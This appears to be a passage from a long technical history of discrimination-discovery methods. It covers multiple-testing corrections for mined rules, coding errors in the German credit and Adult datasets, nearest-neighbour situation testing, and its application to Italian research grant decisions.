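The formula fails for very small groups. In the German credit rule with a lift of 9, only the two people over 52 were labelled bad, out of 18 people in the context. Both products under the square root are therefore zero, so the interval has zero width even though the older group has only two people. Exact methods avoid this error and give a range of 16% to 100% for the rate of bad labels among the older people and 0% to 21% among the others.

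### A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 153

If the two bad labels had fallen at random among the 18 people, every pair would have been equally likely to receive them. There are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and only one consists of the two older people. The probability of the observed result would therefore be 1 in 153, or 0.65%. This is the rule's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if age and label are unrelated within the context.

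An investigator who had suspected this group in advance, and tested only that group, could reasonably take a probability of 0.65% seriously. But the program found the rule by searching many. There were 20 million rules about protected groups at a minimum support of 0.3%, and this rule has a support of 0.2%, so it comes from an even larger collection. If each of 20 million rules had a 1-in-153 chance of looking this striking, about 131,000 would look this striking even if no decision depended on a protected attribute. The real number would be different, because many contexts are too small or too uniform to produce such a result.

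Overlap between rules does not change this expected number, but it makes the false findings cluster. If the two older savers share five other attribute values, the rule has 32 versions about the same two people, so one coincidence looks like a pattern that recurs in many contexts.

### Correcting for millions of comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error probability by the number of tests. For 20 million tests and an overall error probability of 5%, a rule needs a p-value of at most 1 in 400 million. A rule that covers two people in the German credit data cannot meet this threshold, because even if they were the only people with the bad label among all 1,000, its p-value would be 1 in 499,500.

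The smallest context that could pass the correction has 32 people, half of them protected, with every protected person refused and everyone else accepted. Its extended lift is only 2. Large, balanced contexts are therefore more likely to pass, and they are almost the opposite of the contexts with the highest extended lift.

The Bonferroni correction remains valid however much the rules overlap, but it counts 32 versions of one rule as 32 separate tests, which makes it stricter than necessary. The Holm–Bonferroni method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

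Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different goal in 1995. Their procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. It sorts the m p-values, compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i / m, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Five invented p-values show the difference:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
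|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts one finding, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Overlapping rules cause two problems for the false discovery rate. First, the guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but arbitrary dependence requires stricter limits, by a factor of about 17 for 20 million tests. Second, even with stricter limits, the procedure counts rules rather than groups of people. If one real niche produces 950 overlapping rules, the list can include 50 false rules about unrelated people and still have a false share of 5%. An analyst who merges the 950 rules into one finding then has one real finding and up to 50 false ones.

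Recent work on auditing models applies this procedure to groups the auditor chose beforehand. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag subgroups for which a model performs differently. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines it with several tests in simulations of 1,000 people divided into 26 groups, or about 38 people each. In these simulations, a disparity counts only if it exceeds a set tolerance. The groups do not overlap, so the results do not carry over to a miner that searches nested contexts.

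### Permutation tests and held-out records

A permutation test can account for the overlap. The analyst shuffles the protected attributes among the records, keeping each person's protected attributes together, then repeats the entire search and notes the smallest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst accepts a rule from the real data only if its p-value is lower than the smallest p-value from at least 950 of the shuffled searches. Because shuffling leaves the contexts unchanged, 32 versions of one rule tend to succeed or fail together in the shuffled data too.

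Repeating the analysis on shuffled data can take a lot of computing time. Ruggieri and colleagues needed 684 seconds to extract and check the rules at a support of 0.3%, so 1,000 repetitions would have taken about eight days, even without the search for itemsets. Shuffling across the whole dataset also breaks the connection between attributes such as sex and income. If income is a legitimate reason for refusal, the analyst should shuffle only among people with similar incomes.

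Another approach is to search one part of the data and test the findings on the rest. *FairTest* (2015), a tool for software developers, divides the people in the first part by whichever attribute gives subsets with the strongest average association between the protected attribute and the outcome, then divides those subsets in the same way. It keeps a division only if at least one subset has a stronger association than the group it came from, and it discards subsets of fewer than 100 people. It tests the remaining subsets on the held-out records, using permutation tests for individual subsets where the samples are small, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction to the p-values and confidence intervals. It ranks the subsets with significant associations by the lower end of their confidence intervals and drops any whose effect is no stronger than in a larger group that contains it.

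On the Adult census data, the search found 108 contexts, of which 57 were significant and 10 reached the final report. The smallest reported context had 104 people. The correction had to cover only 108 tests instead of millions, because the search did not use the held-out records to choose the contexts. Developers lose this protection if they look at the results, think of a new question and test it on the same records, so *FairTest* requires them to state in advance how many investigations they plan and reserves a separate test set for each.

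This approach works worst for small subgroups. A minimum size of 100 people is a tenth of the German credit dataset, and holding out half of the records would leave only one or two of the three older "women" on whom the used-car rule is based. The search can also miss a disadvantage that appears only when two attributes are combined, because it stops if no single split strengthens the association.

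The search can also penalise each additional condition. In *Robust subgroup discovery*, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021) treat a subgroup as useful only if it shortens the total description of the data, including the description of the subgroup. They show that this criterion is equivalent to a statistical test with a penalty for multiple testing. Their subgroups form an ordered list without overlaps, so one coincidence cannot appear as 32 versions of the same subgroup. They applied the method to the effect of social background on the grades of engineering students in Colombia.

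### Planting a known group in synthetic data

Real decision records don't show who suffered discrimination, so researchers create artificial ones in which they know. *FairTest* used about a million synthetic people with sex, race and income drawn from US census data. An initially fair algorithm gave each person a random output of 0 or 1. The experimenters then chose ten subgroups by location and race and made the output depend on income within them, for example by giving a 1 to 60% of people with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes. The tool reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, and weaker ones in larger groups. It often missed weak disparities in small groups, but in these trials it never reported a disparity that the experimenters had not introduced.

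Logistic regression estimates how much each attribute changes the odds of a decision while the others stay the same. Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, recommend it for validating mined rules, partly because lawyers and economists already know it. *Association Rule Mining Meets Regression Analysis* (2022) compares rule mining with a method that combines rules and regression. In the combined method, each mined rule suggests which attributes to include in a regression, and a selection procedure then keeps the best models.

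The experiment simulated hiring decisions in 12 datasets of 10,000 applicants. The datasets contained one, two or three planted groups, with or without overlap and misleading similarities to other applicants. Each group made up 25% of the applicants and consisted of people in a certain age category who shared some other attribute values. Its members had an 80% chance of rejection, compared with 50% for everyone else. For each dataset, the researchers tried minimum supports from 1% to 10% and minimum confidences from 50% to 95%.

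Rule mining produced 12.87 rules per run on average and as many as 139. On average, 6.58 of these matched a planted group only in part and 3.52 added conditions that did not belong to it, leaving fewer than three that described a planted group exactly or in slightly broader terms. The combined method returned fewer than one model for every twelve rules, and its models were mostly useful. However, its median number of exact matches was zero, so at least half the runs had none. The combined method also performed worse when there were two or three groups without overlap or noise, because the researchers' method of generating the data created unintended correlations between attributes.

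Each planted group had 2,500 members, which made the groups easier to detect. But the regressions included each attribute separately and no combinations, so they were poorly suited to confirming intersectional discrimination. For example, if a company rejects older applicants only when they have held a certain role, such a regression spreads the disadvantage over all older applicants and everyone who has held the role.

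Researchers also test subgroup discovery in medical imaging by planting groups in the data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an experiment that added a vertical line, a tag, both or neither to chest X-rays. Without access to information about which images had which marks, the discovery methods separated all four groups and recovered the differences in the model's accuracy. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, so the result does not extend to faint disparities. *FairSelect* (2026) tests methods for correcting bias on synthetic data, and gives each dataset the kind of bias that a particular correction is supposed to remove. Success on such data is a minimum requirement, since real records rarely contain a single, isolated bias.

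### Who the people in German credit were

Statistical corrections cannot fix a rule if the attribute names are wrong. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the German credit dataset back to older German sources and found serious errors in its documentation. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) provides the corrected version. The old documentation described everyone with one of the personal-status codes as a non-single woman, but that code also covers single men, so it does not reveal a borrower's sex.

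This error undermines every German credit rule about women in the Pisa papers. The three older "women" who wanted a used car could all have been single men. The lift of 6.06 was calculated correctly, but for a mixture of two groups that no law protects as a unit. The check in which Ruggieri and colleagues replaced their protected groups with "single men" has the same problem, since the single men are in the other category. The lift-9 rule does not mention personal status, so this particular error does not affect it.

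The code for foreign workers is reversed. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the old documentation implies fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. Eight of the Pisa group's 15 protected combinations include "foreign worker", an item that actually matches nearly all the German borrowers and hardly any foreign ones. Many of the 20 million rules must therefore be near-copies of rules without that item. The correction also reverses the example Ruggieri and colleagues used to illustrate their second inference theorem. With the right code, the foreign workers are the ones who all had the good label.

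The label records repayment, not the bank's lending decision. Fabris and colleagues explain that the bank granted loans to everyone in the dataset between 1973 and 1975, and that a bad label means the borrower did not pay every instalment on time. The data therefore cannot show whom the bank refused. If the bank had accepted older applicants only when their finances were exceptionally good, those borrowers might have repaid more reliably than others, and discrimination against them would look like an advantage.

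The dataset also has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank's normal business, because its creators oversampled them to reach 300 out of 1,000. Oversampling changes the lifts. Suppose two groups in the data have bad-label rates of 50% and 20%, a risk ratio of 2.5. If the creators had sampled bad loans at ten times the rate of good ones, the real rates would be 9.1% and 2.4%, a risk ratio of 3.7. The odds ratio is 4 in both cases, so it is the safer measure for data sampled by outcome.

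Fabris and colleagues note that the coding errors do not affect numerical results for models that use the raw attributes, but do invalidate exploratory analysis and explanations. Discrimination discovery is exploratory analysis, so the errors affect it more than most other uses of the data. The rule-mining experiments still provide evidence about running times and the number of rules, but not about how a German bank treated women or foreigners.

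Researchers have been slow to adopt the correction. The UCI Machine Learning Repository still distributes the original dataset with the old description of foreign workers. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports 690 men and 310 women in German credit, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) derives each borrower's sex from the old personal-status categories. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that German credit was the second most used dataset in the research it reviewed, with 37 uses, behind Adult with 48.

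### What the income threshold does to Adult

Adult's attributes are better documented, but its outcome is based on an arbitrary income limit. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a 1994 US census survey and reconstructed a slightly larger version with exact incomes. The limit of $50,000 was nearly twice the median income of $26,000. About 76% of the population earned less than the limit, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

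With low income as the negative outcome, women's extended lift in the whole population is only 89 / 76 = 1.17. Because 76% of the population has a low income, even a group whose members all had low incomes would have a lift of only 1.32. Setting the income limit at the median would raise this maximum to 2. When Ding and colleagues varied the limit from $6,000 to $70,000, the measured disparities in a model's predictions changed substantially. A finding of unequal income in Adult should therefore hold at several limits before an analyst relies on it.

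The high limit also distorts comparisons of accuracy. A standard logistic regression was correct for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, but 85% of people overall. Predicting a low income for every woman would have been correct for 89% of them, so an auditor who compared only these accuracies might mistakenly conclude that the model served these groups especially well. Fabris and colleagues add that about 7% of the records have missing values and that people tend to under-report their incomes in household surveys.

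Ding and colleagues built five replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. The 2018 versions range from 620,937 records on whether people had moved house to 3,236,107 on whether they were employed. The others cover income, public health insurance and travel time to work. Each includes age, race and sex, and is available for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018.

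Samples of this size make it practical to search one half for small contexts and test them on the other half. Tests in a different state are harder to interpret, because Ding and colleagues found that disparities varied greatly between states. A context that disappears in the second state may still have been real in the first. Like Adult, the new datasets contain no decisions by an employer or lender.

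## Comparing each person with nearest neighbours, 2011–2013

A significance test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between women and men in one context, but it can't show that those women and men were otherwise comparable. An employer can still reply that the rejected women lacked a qualification that the men had. Investigators can address this objection by sending an employer two applicants who differ only in sex or ethnicity. In 2011 Luong Thanh Binh, a doctoral student at the IMT Institute in Lucca, worked with Ruggieri and Turini on a way to imitate this comparison using records of past decisions.

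### Paired testers

*Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013) describes the original method, which lawyers call situation testing. An organisation recruits pairs of research assistants, called testers, who apply for the same job or turn up at the same nightclub. It selects them, trains them and gives them credentials so that the two in each pair appear equally suitable. One may be black and the other white. If the white testers do markedly better, the organisation has prima facie evidence of discrimination, which is enough to prove the claim unless the other side rebuts it.

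Testers are useful because discrimination is hard to prove in other ways. Ringelheim (2019) points out that claimants in civil cases have to establish the facts they allege, while discrimination often leaves no material traces. European law eases this by sharing the burden of proof. Once a claimant shows facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the defendant has to prove otherwise. According to *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, a chapter of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, some national courts accept evidence from situation testing. The handbook's section on *Circumstances irrelevant for the finding of discrimination* describes a Swedish case in which law students tested nightclubs and restaurants. The Supreme Court let them sue, although they had gone there to collect evidence.

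In *Situation Testing for Employment Discrimination in the United States of America*, Bendick (2007) counted more than 30 American labour-market studies over the preceding decade. They typically documented discrimination by 20% to 40% of employers.

Such tests are expensive, and they only work for decisions that an outsider can apply for, which rules out promotions, for example. A single pair also proves little, since an employer with one vacancy has to reject at least one of them. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives a similar reason for comparing several people on each side, which is that courts require claimants to rule out random circumstances. Its later version of the method changes one side of the comparison to the neighbours of a counterfactual person.

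### Finding the testers in past records

The 2011 method works in the reverse order, starting with a member of the protected group who has already been refused and then searching the records for people who could have served as testers. *Generalized discrimination discovery on semi-structured data supported by ontology* (Luong, 2011) sets out the procedure in five steps.

1. The analyst names the protected group and the attributes that may lawfully affect the decision. Only these attributes count towards similarity, so the choice of them shapes every later result.
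2. For each refused member of the protected group, r, the program calculates the distance to every other record.
3. It picks the k nearest members of the protected group, leaving out r, and the k nearest people outside it.
4. It calculates the refusal rate among the protected neighbours, p₁, and among the unprotected neighbours, p₂. The difference is diff(r) = p₁ − p₂.
5. If diff(r) is at least a threshold t, the program labels r "discriminated".

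Suppose k is 8, and the bank refused six of a woman's eight female neighbours and three of her eight male ones. Her difference is 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375, so she receives the label at any threshold up to 0.375. Luong cites British sex discrimination legislation for a threshold of 0.05, or five percentage points. Romei and colleagues double this to 0.10 to be stricter.

The distance has to combine attributes of different kinds. For a numerical attribute such as age, the program divides the gap between two people by the attribute's standard deviation, so that loan amounts in the thousands don't swamp ages in the tens. For a nominal attribute, whose values have no order, it checks only whether the two values match. It turns ordered values, such as savings bands, into numbers, for example by spacing them equally between 0 and 1. The Pisa experiments add up the numerical gaps and use the share of nominal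 attributes that differ. Two invented applicants show the arithmetic:

| Attribute | First applicant | Second applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount (standard deviation 2,500) | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.40 |
| Age (standard deviation 10) | 30 | 35 | 0.50 |
| Savings, in five bands | second | third | 0.25 |
| Housing and loan purpose | rent, used car | rent, furniture | 0.50 (one of two differs) |
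| Distance | | | 1.65 |

In this example, a different loan purpose counts as much as a five-year difference in age. This weighting follows from the spread of ages in the data and the number of nominal attributes, not from a loan officer's judgment.

Because the method compares people by distance, the analyst no longer has to cut age or income into ranges first, as rule mining requires. The method also handles numerical decisions. For an interest rate, p₁ and p₂ become the shares of neighbours who pay at least as much as r, and the analyst sets a second threshold to define which rates count as unfavourable.

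The program can also calculate the difference for people who received the benefit, by comparing acceptance rates. A positive value then means that r's group was accepted more often than similar people outside it, perhaps because of affirmative action. The label applies only to people who were refused, to keep these cases separate from disadvantage.

### How much a handful of neighbours can prove

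Eight or sixteen people make a small sample, and some differences will arise by chance. Luong therefore adds a Wald interval, which is the same confidence interval that analysts use for a rule's risk difference, with k people in each group. The same two refusal rates, 75% and 37.5%, give very different intervals as k grows:

| k | Protected neighbours refused | Unprotected neighbours refused | Difference | 95% interval |
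|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.08 to 0.83 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| 32 | 24 | 12 | 0.375 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

The stricter version of the method replaces a positive difference with the lower end of its interval, or with zero if the interval includes zero. At a threshold of 0.10, only the person with 32 neighbours on each side would then receive the label.

If the bank refused all of the protected neighbours and none of the others, the interval wrongly shrinks to a point, as it did for the German credit rule about two older savers. With k = 4, the program would report a difference of exactly 1, although the exact ranges for the two refusal rates overlap (about 40% to 100% and 0% to 60%). Luong warns that the interval becomes imprecise when k is very low and mentions exact methods as an alternative.

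The labels of different people are also not independent evidence. Two similar women share many of the same neighbours, so one man who unexpectedly got a loan can push several women over the threshold.

### From labelled people to a subgroup

A list of labelled individuals may help a claimant, but a regulator can't tell from it what kind of applicant to investigate. The method therefore runs an ordinary learning program on the labels to find combinations of attributes that separate labelled people from the rest.

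C4.5, a widely used program of this type, builds a decision tree. It tries each attribute and chooses the split that best separates the two sorts of people, then repeats this within each branch until further splits improve the separation too little. Each path from the root to a final branch, or leaf, is a list of conditions such as "savings below 100 and loan longer than two years". If most people in a leaf carry the label, the conditions leading to it describe a context, as an itemset does. Rule learners such as RIPPER and PART produce similar lists of conditions directly.

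The learner uses data only from members of the protected group. People outside the group never receive the label, so if the data included them, the resulting rules would mainly restate that the labelled people are women.

Precision and recall measure how well a leaf describes the labelled people. Precision is the share of people in the leaf who carry the label, and recall is the share of all labelled people who are in the leaf.

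Luong tried the neighbour comparison on the German credit dataset, treating non-single women as the protected group and the "bad" label as a refusal of credit. But the "women" include single men because of the dataset's coding fault, and the label records trouble with repayment. The experiment can therefore illustrate the procedure, but it is not evidence about women's access to credit.

More than 60% of the refused "women" had a difference of at least 0.1. If 30% of all neighbours had the bad label regardless of group, about 28% of people would reach that difference by chance alone with 16 neighbours on each side. At k = 16, fewer than 7% of those with the good label had a difference of 0.1 or more in their favour, which is evidence of a real disparity in the data.

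With 32 neighbours on each side, the program labelled 65 of the 109 refused "women". The main leaf of the resulting tree contained 50 of the 65 and nine people without the label, giving a precision of 85% (50 of 59) and a recall of 77%. Only 15 of the 50 people outside that leaf were labelled. The leaf's single list of conditions covers most of the cases and is far easier to read than thousands of overlapping rules. But the tree describes which people the neighbour comparison labelled, so it reproduces any mistakes in the labels, and its high precision is not evidence that they are right.

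Changing k changes the labels, and therefore the tree. Suppose 12 of a woman's 32 nearest protected neighbours received the bad decision, as did 8 of her 32 nearest unprotected neighbours. The difference is 0.125, so at a threshold of 0.10 she is labelled as discriminated against. At k = 8, the counts may be three and three, and she loses the label. C4.5 may then split on another attribute near the root, which replaces every condition further down, even though no decision in the data has changed. An analyst who finds the same leaf at k = 8 and k = 32 has better reason to investigate it than one who has tried only one value.

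### How many neighbours, and how near

The difference in refusal rates between two sets of k neighbours can only change in steps of 1/k. To meet a threshold of 0.10, a person needs one extra refusal among the protected neighbours when k = 8, two when k = 16 and four when k = 32. The smallest qualifying difference is 0.125 in all three cases, but at k = 8 it comes from a single neighbour.

A large k causes the opposite problem. The two sets then include people who have little in common with r, and everyone's difference approaches the gap between the two groups as a whole, which is the overall comparison the method was meant to improve on. In German credit, 109 of the 310 "women" have the bad label (35.2%), against 191 of the other 690 people (27.7%). If each set included its whole group, the difference would be 0.075 for everybody. The method would then label no one at a threshold of 0.10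 and all 109 at a threshold of 0.05.

Ruggieri and Turini advise analysts to plot the differences for several values of k before choosing one. The plot shows how much the results depend on k, but not which value is correct. It also gives analysts another chance to search for a striking result, so they should choose k before looking at the labels.

A person's k nearest neighbours may not be very similar to them. If the records contain only 40 members of a protected group, the nearest 32 make up most of the group, however much its members differ. Neighbours from the smaller group also tend to be further away than those from the larger group, so they are worse matches. Luong's definitions allow for a maximum distance, beyond which a person does not count as a neighbour. This removes poor matches but can leave only two or three neighbours from one group, or none.

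The problem is acute when groups live apart. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) compares situation testing with consistency, which averages the differences between each person's decision and those of their nearest neighbours from any group. Suppose all the black applicants live in one neighbourhood and all the white applicants in another, and a bank refuses the first group and accepts the second. Everyone's nearest neighbours then have the same decision as they do, so consistency is perfect although discrimination is as severe as it could be. Situation testing would compare black applicants with white neighbours across the boundary and find a difference of 1. However, a strict maximum distance would exclude those neighbours and make the comparison impossible.

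Even close neighbours can differ systematically. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, give the example of working hours, which may differ between women and men in the same neighbourhood and also affect pay. To correct for this, they estimate each person's propensity score e, the probability that someone with that person's attributes belongs to the protected group. They then weight each unprotected neighbour by e/(1 − e), so that people who resemble the protected group count for more.

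In an invented neighbourhood, an employer rejected six of eight women for a bonus. The employer also rejected three of the four men who work part-time, but none of the four who work full-time. The unweighted difference is 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375. If e is 0.8 for the part-time men and 0.2 for the full-time men, their weights are 4 and 0.25. The men's weighted rejection rate is 12/17, or 71%, and the difference falls to 0.04. Almost all of the apparent disadvantage came from comparing part-time women with full-time men. Qureshi and colleagues then fit a regression tree to the weighted differences instead of to yes-or-no labels, which avoids treating differences of 0.11 and 0.60 alike.

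Small errors in the records can also change who a person's nearest neighbours are. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, proves a condition under which this can't happen. If errors move each record by at most ε, the distance between two people can change by up to 2ε, because both records may move. The farthest neighbour can therefore move 2ε farther away while the nearest non-neighbour comes 2ε closer. The neighbours stay the same if the nearest non-neighbour was originally more than 4ε farther away than the farthest neighbour.

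Maity tested the theory on Adult, on bank marketing records and on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. Each person had ten neighbours from a single pool, and the model's predictions stayed fixed while the attributes were changed slightly. Neighbours changed most often in COMPAS, where the gaps were smallest, and the audit scores changed with them. The same reasoning applies to each of the two sets in situation testing. With k = 8, replacing one neighbour can change a person's difference by 0.125, which is enough to create or remove a label. The guarantee doesn't help when two people tie for last place, because the gap is then zero. Ties are common when most attributes are categories, and Luong breaks them by record number, so the order of rows in a file can determine who is labelled a victim.

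A fixed k may also make the method less sensitive. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, compared it at k = 32 with coarsened exact matching, which puts numerical attributes into ranges and then compares only people who agree on every attribute. Where no exact match exists, their version matches on fewer attributes. They used the Adult dataset, records of parole supervision in New York State and records of inmates in New York City. In one test on Adult, they introduced discrimination by changing the outcomes of 5% or 10% of people in each group, to the disadvantage of non-white people. The matching scores changed visibly, while the neighbour scores varied less throughout. Pappadà and Pauli suggest that scores based on groups of fixed size may be less sensitive than those based on very small matched groups.

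The matching score is the person's own outcome, 0 or 1, minus the success rate of the matched unprotected people. The drawback of that sensitivity is that any refused person with even one successful match scores below zero, whatever happened to other members of the protected group. The neighbour method also requires other protected people to have fared badly.

### Correcting labels before training a model

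Luong also uses the labels to correct training data, because a model trained on past decisions can learn to repeat them. For each refused member of the protected group who carries the label, the program changes the decision to an acceptance. It leaves all other records unchanged, and the analyst can then train any type of model on the corrected data.

To test the idea on the Adult dataset, Luong trained each learning program twice, once on the original data and once on the corrected data. Luong then ran the neighbour comparison on the models' predictions for a separate test set and measured what share of the protected people with negative predictions were flagged.

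| Learning program | Flagged, original data | Flagged, corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 4.24% | 1.07% |
| PART | 12.62% | 2.3% |

The correction lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. It cut the flagged share by roughly three-quarters for C4.5 and four-fifths for PART.

These results show that the models learned from the corrected labels and that the effect extended to people outside the training data. They are weaker evidence that the models became fairer, because the same neighbour measure determines which labels are corrected and which cases the test flags. If the measure misses a disadvantage, perhaps because the distance includes a proxy attribute, neither the correction nor the test will detect it. The accuracy figures compare predictions with the recorded outcomes in the test set, so if some of those outcomes are unfair, a model can lose accuracy by making the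 fairer predictions the analyst wanted.

### 3,790 applications for Italian research funding

By 2013 the Pisa group had tested its methods mainly on public datasets collected for other purposes. Romei and colleagues then obtained anonymised records of real decisions from "Future in Research", a 2008 scheme in which the Italian research ministry offered grants to young scientists. The scheme received 3,790 proposals. It had two programmes, one for principal investigators aged up to 33 without a tenured post and one for those aged up to 39 with a tenured post.

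Each proposal first went to peer reviewers, who scored its scientific relevance, impact, technical value and partnership. Only proposals with the maximum total of 40 points went on to an interview with a national panel. Very few got that far:

| Programme | Women who passed peer review | Men who passed peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Without tenure | 31 of 923 (3.4%) | 43 of 881 (4.9%) |
| With tenure | 31 of 792 (3.9%) | 100 of 1,194 (8.4%) |

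The risk differences in rejection are small, at 0.015 and 0.045, because reviewers rejected nearly everyone. The gap is clearer in the relative chance of passing. A woman's chance was 69% of a man's in the first programme and about 46% in the second.

Romei and colleagues first ran a logistic regression, controlling for age, publications, costs, region and research area. In the programme for tenured applicants, women's odds of passing were 0.42 times men's, a difference significant at the 99% level. In the other programme, the ratio was 0.72 and not significant. The regression showed a disparity among tenured applicants, but not whether it was spread evenly or concentrated in certain kinds of proposal.

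They then compared each rejected woman's proposal with the eight most similar proposals by women and the eight most similar by men. They studied only the peer review, partly because the interview panel met the candidates and could have reacted to things absent from the data, such as how well someone answered questions. The largest differences were in the impact scores. Women from southern Italy, a historically disadvantaged region, showed no greater difference than women in general.

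At a threshold of 0.10, the program labelled 26% of the rejected women in the first programme and 38% in the second. Because so few proposals succeeded, a woman received the label if her male neighbours had just one more success than her female neighbours. With the pass rates in the table, the program would have labelled about 26% and 40% of the women even if it had picked neighbours at random. If women and men had passed at the same rate, random neighbours would still have led it to label about 21% and 28%. Most of the labels could therefore have arisen without any bias, so the case for discrimination in particular niches depends on what the learning programs and the later regressions added.

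The labels were hard to describe with a classifier. The most accurate model, a C4.5 tree, classified 82% of the women correctly in the first programme and 75% in the second. But it had 2,051 leaves for the 892 rejected proposals in the first programme and 4,645 for 761 proposals in the second, too many to check with a lawyer. A RIPPER model with about a dozen rules was readable, but only 34% of the women it picked out in the first programme and 41% in the second had the label, little more than the labelled shares in the data. Romei and colleagues therefore gave up on a complete description and selected four rules from the ten best models, considering each rule's precision, recall and odds ratio, how easy it was to interpret, and whether it related to known stereotypes.

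| Context | Women passed | Men passed | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: life sciences, no tenure; at least two young researchers costing €244,000 or more; at most 12 publications, with 8.4 or more authors on average | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.165 |
| R2: physical and analytical chemistry, tenured; total cost of at least €1,358,000; aged 35 or under | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 0.194 |
| R3: no tenure; at least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for established ones | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 0.161 |
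| R4: tenured; aged 32 or under; request of at least €310,000 | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 0.07 |

To validate the contexts, they ran a separate regression within each one. Ordinary logistic regression can't estimate a coefficient for sex when no woman has passed, because the best-fitting value is infinite, so they used Firth's version, which penalises extreme coefficients to keep the estimate finite. The coefficient for women was significant at the 90% level in R1, 95% in R2 and 99% in R4, but not in R3.

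For R3, they found a possible explanation. Women in this context tended to spend a higher proportion of their staff budget on established researchers, whereas the call for proposals emphasised hiring young ones, and reviewers may have marked the women down for this. The call set no limit on the proportion, so whether this would justify the result is a legal question.

R1 and R2 also rest on very few successes. If the two successful proposals in R1 had fallen at random among the 33, both would have gone to men about 5% of the time. For R2 the figure is 19%. The regressions control for other attributes, but the coefficients in these two contexts are about as large as their standard errors, so an ordinary test would not find them significant. Firth regressions usually use a different test, which may explain the significance stars in the published table. The researchers also ran the regressions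 on the same proposals they had searched to find the contexts, so the significance levels don't account for that search.

R4 is the most persuasive of the four. It covers 201 proposals, and if the 17 successes were allocated at random, women would receive at most one of them only about 0.5% of the time. Its published odds ratio of 9.6 is not comparable with the others, because for R1 to R3 Romei and colleagues added one to each cell of the two-by-two table to avoid dividing by zero. With the same correction, R4's odds ratio is 5.1. R4 also has the lowest average difference between neighbours, below the threshold of 0.10, so a ranking by that measure alone would have put it last. Only about half of its rejected women carried the label.

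Romei and colleagues concluded that the rules reveal prima facie evidence of discrimination in contexts that nobody had proposed beforehand. They interpreted R1 as possible statistical discrimination, in which reviewers who could not tell how much an applicant had contributed to papers with many authors may have relied on a stereotype about women. The records can't confirm this because they include the number of each applicant's publications but no accurate measure of scientific productivity and nothing about professional networks. Two neighbours with twelve papers each may therefore have had very different reputations among the reviewers.

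## Choosing the attributes that make two people similar

The Italian researchers could match applicants only on what the ministry had recorded. Even with perfect records, an analyst has to decide which attributes two people must share before a difference in their treatment counts as evidence of discrimination. This choice determines which items can appear in a context in rule mining and which attributes enter the distance in the neighbour method. Leaving out a legitimate reason for a decision produces false findings of discrimination, while including an attribute that stands in for the protected group hides real discrimination.

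Suppose 100 black and 100 white people with similar incomes apply to a bank for loans. The bank refuses 60% of applicants from the north of the city and 10% of those from the south:

| Area | Black applicants refused | White applicants refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% for both |
| South | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% for both |
| Whole city | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% and 20% |

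An analyst who ignores the area finds a risk difference of 0.30. One who adds the area to the context, or chooses only neighbours from the same area, finds a difference of zero. Now suppose the same counts describe women and men who apply to a haulage company, and "north" means having no experience of driving a truck. The results are the same, but in this case zero seems to be the right answer, and it seems wrong to treat 0.30 as a sign of discrimination.

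### Resolving and proxy attributes

Starting from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues named the two kinds of attribute in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A resolving attribute is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy attribute is also an effect of the protected attribute, but one we think should not affect the decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of college admissions. If race influences the choice of major and some majors are more competitive, the major can justify a difference in admission rates. If race influences where people live and the college selects by postcode, the postcode is a proxy.

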